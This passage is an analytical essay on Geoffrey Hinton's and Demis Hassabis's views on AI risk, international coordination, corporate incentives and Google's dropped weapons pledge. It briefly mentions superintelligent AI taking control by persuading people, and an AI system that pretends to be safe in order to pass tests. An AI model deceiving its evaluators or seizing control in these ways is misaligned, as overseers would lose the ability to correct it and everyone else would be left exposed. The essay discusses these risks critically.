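One of the guests asked Hassabis who had any incentive to regulate AI, when politicians were trying to catch up and companies wanted to make money. Hassabis agreed that there would be a coordination problem and said it required some form of international cooperation. He thought people had "a few years to get our act together", and he wanted leading researchers and laboratories to demand such cooperation as AGI came closer. He was hopeful because he believed in human ingenuity and adaptability. He said the chatbots of 2024 would have amazed AI researchers 25 years earlier, yet society had adapted to them seamlessly.

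The example gives little reason to hope for cooperation. People got used to chatbots individually, by finding them useful, and no country had to give anything up. An agreement to limit AI would ask governments and companies to give up an advantage and trust their rivals to do the same. If people adapt quickly to each new system, they may feel less need for an agreement.

Hinton expected it to be very hard for governments to collaborate against misuse, again citing autonomous weapons, which they had no intention of giving up. He was much more hopeful about collaboration to prevent an AI takeover, where "we're all in the same boat". He said the Chinese Communist Party does not want AI to be in control, because the party wants to be in control itself.

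Hinton reasons that a government can benefit from misusing AI, whereas no government gains from a takeover by machines. Another guest later cited the response to Covid as an example of how quickly people can mobilise against a common enemy. But a shared interest is enough only if governments believe in the danger and think that their own programmes add to it. A government that expects to control its own AI may see a rival's lead as the greater threat and so keep racing, however much it would hate to lose control.

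Hassabis described the companies in similar terms at Stanford in 2026, saying they were in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. A laboratory that takes longer to make a system safe gives an advantage to one that does not, and he said that rivalry between the United States and China added a second race. Hinton's forecast implies that fear of takeover can end the dilemma, because nobody gains by winning a race to build something that will take power from them. This is true for a government that shares the fear, but governments that do not share it will keep racing.

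### What governments have done since

Hassabis told the *Nobel Minds* audience that global summits on AI safety had taken place in Britain and South Korea and that the next would be in France. He wanted faster and more intense discussion. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, which critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. Hassabis told Axios there that countries seemed to be cooperating less and that this "doesn't bode well". He said rules had to be international or nations would compete, but he had no specific plan for bringing such rules about.

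At Davos the following January, Hassabis said he would like minimum safety standards and perhaps a slightly slower pace, which would need coordination. He was still sure that the best minds could solve the technical problem if they had time and worked together, but he now acknowledged that they might not get the chance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who was on stage with him, also wanted more time. But Amodei said his company could not slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He preferred to stop selling them advanced chips. That might slow China down without its cooperation, but it is unlikely to encourage China to cooperate.

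In July 2026 Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He repeated that people could deal with the technical risks if they gave themselves time and space, and added that "we aren't doing that". He proposed an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry and overseen by the government. Laboratories would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. He hoped shared international standards would follow.

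This is considerably stricter than the adaptable rules he had recommended in Stockholm. It also starts with one country, although he had said in Paris that rules needed to be international. That makes the plan easier to carry out, since the United States could begin without China's agreement and foreign developers would have to comply if they wanted American customers. But the body would have little power over a Chinese laboratory that did not need those customers, and Amodei gave competition from such laboratories as the reason for not slowing down.

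By then the American government had shown that it could act quickly. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of its next model to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". It was evidence that a government that had favoured light regulation could change its mind, though no other country was involved.

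In October, *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. His forecast that governments would discover their common interest had its best test so far a month later. Donald Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

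The same article reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, had warned a few days earlier that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The warning is close to what Hinton said on *Nobel Minds* and supports his guess that the Party would see the danger. However, some readers take it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy, and the journal did not call for a slowdown. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

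The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting concerned military uses of AI, where Hinton had expected governments to cooperate least. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. This is one side's oral account and far from a treaty, but governments have not yet signed a treaty on the danger where Hinton expected the most cooperation either.

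Hinton told Hoover that same month that politicians had not really understood the threat of takeover, because they were busy with other problems such as bias and jobs. That would explain why a shared interest has produced so little. He also repeated that people should try to make AI that cares about them, because he did not expect humans to stay in control. This makes his forecast harder to rely on, since the Chinese Communist Party might well cooperate to remain in charge, but has much less reason to cooperate on a plan that puts a caring AI in charge instead.

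## Hinton's banquet speech, Google, and what each man said of the other

Hinton and Hassabis gave their Nobel lectures on 8 December, the day before they recorded *Nobel Minds*. Hinton's *Boltzmann Machines* (2024) explained the network he had invented with Sejnowski. Kalvapalle (2024) reports that Hinton promised the audience "something very foolish", to explain a complicated technical idea without equations. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* reports his joke that he and Sejnowski had once been so sure the brain worked like their machine that they expected the Nobel Prize in medicine. The article mentions no warning about AI in the lecture.

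Hassabis (2024) mentioned risk briefly in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, a set of slides mostly about AlphaFold and other scientific work. On one slide, he wrote that his team had consulted more than 30 experts in biosecurity and bioethics about AlphaFold. On a later one, near the end, he wrote that a technology as transformative as AGI requires "exceptional care and foresight". The slides don't list any specific way AGI might go wrong.

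Hassabis's criteria for problems that suit AI help explain why his success with proteins is weak evidence that people can control AGI. He listed three features: a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulation. Protein folding has all three. A typical protein could take about 10^300 shapes, researchers had already worked out some 170,000 structures, and a competition every two years checked predictions against experiments. Controlling a system cleverer than people has no comparable measure of success, because a safe system and one pretending to be safe might pass the same tests. There is also no data from earlier superintelligent systems.

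### The banquet speech

The laureates received their prizes on 10 December and then went to a banquet at Stockholm City Hall. Hinton's speech there, which BetaKit printed in full, is three paragraphs long.

He began with the benefits, saying that AI would provide knowledgeable assistants that raise productivity in almost every industry. This would be "a wonderful advance for all humanity" if people could share the gains equally. An example he gave in a July 2025 podcast, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), shows why that condition is hard to meet. His niece answers letters for a health service, and a chatbot had cut her time per letter from 25 minutes to five. An office with the same number of letters would need only a fifth of the staff. Hinton thought medicine could absorb the extra capacity, because people always want more care, but demand for many other things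 is limited. Employers will keep most of the savings unless governments tax them or workers can bargain for a share.

Hinton then said that AI had already created echo chambers by offering people content that makes them indignant, that authoritarian governments used it for mass surveillance, and that criminals used it for phishing. He warned that people might soon use it to make terrible viruses, and weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. He asked governments and international organisations to give all these short-term risks "urgent and forceful attention".

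But governments carry out the surveillance and buy the weapons, and Hinton had said three days earlier that they would not regulate the weapons. On the podcast, he said he hoped countries would agree to restrict autonomous weapons after seeing them used in war, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War. Such an agreement would come too late for the first victims. The echo chambers can arise without a criminal or a dictator, because a company's software can produce them by holding people's attention, as the company intends.

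Hinton ended his speech with the existential threat from "digital beings" more intelligent than people. He said nobody knew whether people could stay in control, and called for research on how to prevent these beings "from wanting to take control". On *Nobel Minds* the day before, he had called for research on how people could remain the bosses. His banquet request focused on the AI's motives instead, which is much closer to the "maternal instincts" he proposed the following August. On the podcast in July, he explained that he did not think anyone could build an AI smarter than people that was unable to wipe them out, because it could do so just by persuading them to act. He said the only hope was therefore to make sure it did not want to. He compared people to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who needs to be certain that it won't want to kill them when it grows up.

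Other speakers also raised the dangers of AI that day. At the ceremony, Astrid Söderbergh Widding, who chaired the board of the Nobel Foundation, recalled the atomic bomb and said that only "truthful, rule-based international collaboration" could manage the possible consequences of AI and genetic technology. Ellen Moons, who chaired the physics committee, spoke of a collective responsibility to use AI safely and ethically. Hinton went further, telling the banquet guests that "we now have evidence" that if companies motivated by short-term profits create superintelligent beings, "our safety will not be the top priority".

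Hassabis did not answer Hinton from the podium. By custom one laureate speaks for each prize, and David Baker spoke for chemistry, so we can't infer Hassabis's views from his silence. Rosetta Commons' *Our First Nobel* (2024) quotes Baker as saying that progress depends on many people's contributions and that "enlightened immigration policies" benefit everyone.

### The evidence about companies

Hinton did not tell the guests what his evidence was. He was probably thinking of OpenAI, since in October he had accused Altman of caring much less about safety than about profits, and the word "now" suggests something recent. But one company's conduct shows only that a company can put profit ahead of safety, and others might behave differently.

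The following April, in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, Hinton said that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation although there was hardly any already. He thought they should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research, far more than they did. CBS News asked the labs what share they devoted to it, and none gave a number. They may have had commercial reasons to keep the figure secret, but a company devoting a third would have had a good reason to announce it.

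Hinton has since extended the complaint. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he said companies were focusing on short-term profits instead of where AI would eventually lead. In a late May interview, reported on NBC News Clone, an unofficial copy of the broadcaster's site, he said that competition and financial pressure were making even Anthropic lose its focus on safety. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as a central aim. If he is right about both companies, replacing one chief executive with a more careful one will not solve the problem, because the pressure comes from competition.

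Hinton's claim at the banquet is quite weak if taken literally, because hardly any company makes safety its top priority. An airline that did would never fly. Flying is still very safe, because regulators can ground an airline and passengers avoid one whose planes crash. The important question is whether AI companies give safety enough priority, and here the comparison with airlines favours Hinton. Airlines learn from crashes, and the people who weren't killed can demand improvements. People might not get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligence, and no court could make the company pay for the damage.

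A company that cared about its long-term future would also want to avoid that outcome, since its owners would lose control along with everyone else. That is why Hinton's qualifier "short-term" matters. A company that expects a rival to overtake it within months may take a risk it would refuse if it had ten years.

### Hassabis on science inside a company

Hinton's claim applied to Hassabis, who ran an AI laboratory inside one of the world's largest companies. Two months before the speech, Hassabis had given something like a reply when he told Smith that good science can happen anywhere and that private money could pay for the computers it needs. In *Demis Hassabis Interview*, he also says he took Bell Labs as a model and tried to build a "melting pot" of engineers, physicists, biologists and even philosophers.

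AlphaFold is good evidence for this view. A company paid for it, its predictions were accurate, and researchers around the world can use them for free. But Smith had asked about the quality of the science, and Hinton was talking about safety. A laboratory can follow the scientific method carefully and still release a model too early because a competitor is about to release one.

Bell Labs is also an awkward example for Hassabis. Its owner, the American telephone company AT&T, had a regulated monopoly for much of the laboratory's history and could wait decades for research to produce returns, whereas Google DeepMind is in a race. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, drew attention to the difference when he left in August 2026 to start a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose besides profit. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026)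 reports Dean as saying that working outside a public company gave his team room for decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, though Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor in the new business.

In 2025 Hassabis told the journalist Perrigo that he was a scientist first and an entrepreneur second, "mostly because that's the fastest way to do things". In 2022 he had told Perrigo that he would advise against "moving fast and breaking things". The two remarks are in some tension. He joined a large company partly for speed, and its rivals now strongly influence how fast he must go.

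### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton had made a similar deal. Google paid $44 million for a company he had started, and he then worked at Google for ten years, according to Fortune (2024). During Nobel Week, press outlets including BetaKit and the Canadian radio station CJME gave a simple explanation for his resignation, which was that he wanted to speak more freely about the risks of AI.

On the *One Decision* podcast in July 2025, Hinton said the media loved the story of an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth, but "it's a myth". He said he left because he was 75, kept forgetting things and could no longer program effectively. He had wanted to retire, but said he had "totally screwed that up". Wanting to talk about the risks at a particular meeting affected only the exact date he left.

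Hinton's boss at Google had asked him to stay, do safety research and say whatever he liked. Hinton declined because he thought nobody can take a company's money without being influenced by its interests. "Inevitably, you'll do self censorship," he said.

"Myth" is therefore a little strong. Google did not silence Hinton, and he would have retired soon anyway, but he did think he could speak more freely after leaving. His account is also fairer to Google than the popular version, since a company that wanted to hide the risks would probably not have made him that offer.

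Self-censorship is more troubling than a manager's threats, which can be exposed. An employee who censors himself may leave no evidence and may not even notice he is doing it. Self-censorship would affect sincere people too, including Hassabis.

### What they said about each other

In August 2024, Hassabis told Isaacson that researchers were divided over the danger of AI, and placed Hinton at one end of the debate. He described the same division to Perrigo in 2025 without naming anyone. He said that both sides included winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, and that the right answer was "somewhere in the middle". Hinton has won that award, so he was presumably one of the people Hassabis meant.

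Disagreement among experts is a good reason to be uncertain, but it does not show that the truth lies halfway between them. If one group puts the chance of catastrophe near zero and another puts it at 20%, the midpoint is about 10%, and few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Hassabis said there was some evidence that control might be a bit easier than the greatest pessimists thought, but that the risk was still significant and researchers should deal with it in advance.

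Hinton is not quite at one end of the range of opinion either. He puts the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%, much lower than the estimates of people who think it is nearly certain.

Hinton praised Hassabis by name on the podcast. Asked what the companies were not telling the public, he said that many people in them understood the risks. "People like Demis Hassabis for example," he said, really understood and wanted to do something. He thought many others were playing the risks down in public. Hinton named Hassabis as one example and did not call him the only responsible leader in the industry.

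One can trust Hassabis and still distrust Google's incentives. Hinton praised Hassabis's understanding and intentions, but someone with both may still lack the power to delay a product that the company needs. Hinton's remarks about self-censorship are harder to reconcile with his praise. If taking Google's money would inevitably have influenced Hinton, who was 75 and had permission to say what he liked, it must also influence Hassabis, who had a laboratory to lose. Hinton could still believe that Hassabis wants AI to be safe, but he would have to treat what Hassabis says about Google's safety work with some caution. But Hassabis publicly admitted in July 2026 that people were not giving themselves enough time, which suggests that he does not censor himself very thoroughly.

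According to Puresource News, Hinton said in 2026 that language models could become smarter without large amounts of new data by finding and resolving contradictions in what they already believe, and that Hassabis agreed. If they are right, a shortage of human writing to train on will not give safety researchers extra time.

### The weapons pledge

Google's promises about weapons show how far a leader's intentions can bind a company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that it would never use the laboratory's AI for military purposes. In 2018 Google adopted company-wide AI principles. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, says they followed an outcry over Project Maven, a Department of Defense contract. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems.

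Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. Hassabis helped defend the change in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*, which he wrote with Manyika, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that democracies should lead in the global competition to develop it. The company would now keep its work consistent with international law and human rights, and assess whether each project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks.

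The new test gives Google much more discretion. Anyone can see whether a company is breaking a promise not to build weapons, but outsiders cannot easily check how it has weighed benefits against risks. In the same post, Google announced an updated safety framework that covered the danger of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. Google therefore did more about loss of control, the danger Hinton considered existential, on the same day that it weakened its commitment against one of the misuses he had described at the banquet.

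Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military work for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis replied. He cited the need to defend democratic values and said that anyone, including an army, could already use freely available models nearly as good as the best. He said Google would concentrate on work it was uniquely suited to, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, which he called a moral duty.

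These are reasons for a narrower change than the one Google made. It could have allowed work on cyber defence and biosecurity while keeping its promise not to build weapons. Although free models make Google's refusal less effective, they also reduce the need for its help. Hassabis added that the company's principles had not changed, because it had always weighed benefits against harms. That is hard to accept, since the 2018 principles ruled out weapons without any such weighing.

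*Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's attempt, from inside the laboratory, to make it keep its commitment against supporting killer robots. The employee spent several months asking senior people, some well known for their concern about AI ethics, to act, and nearly all declined. This is one person's account, but it supports the view that good intentions accomplish little unless people will take risks for them.

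CBS News reported in April 2025 that Hinton seemed particularly disappointed with Google for reversing its position. He later became less certain about military AI. *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI's role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026) quotes him telling NBC News that "it's more complicated than I used to think". In July 2025 his biggest worry had been that autonomous weapons would let powerful countries invade poor ones without bringing home dead soldiers, the main political obstacle to such wars. But Ukraine is a smaller country defending itself against a larger one, so the same technology can also help the kind of country he feared would be invaded. His change of mind brings him closer to Hassabis's argument about defending democracies, though it does not mean he approves of what Google did.

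### Hassabis's new post

Hassabis gave up the daily management of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis published their messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai said the new role would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI.

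The business was also under pressure. Nolan reports that Google's next flagship model was months late and that the company had lost several leading researchers, including Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and had gone to Anthropic. In July Hassabis had proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. In August Pichai told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work." The two positions are compatible, since Hassabis had not asked Google to slow down alone, but they show that the company intends to keep accelerating until somebody arranges a slowdown.

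Hassabis may now have more influence over governments, because he has more time to talk to them, but he has less control over Google's models. He still advises Kavukcuoglu, who oversees the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Anyone who trusted the laboratory because Hassabis ran it now has to decide whether to trust Kavukcuoglu and Pichai as well.
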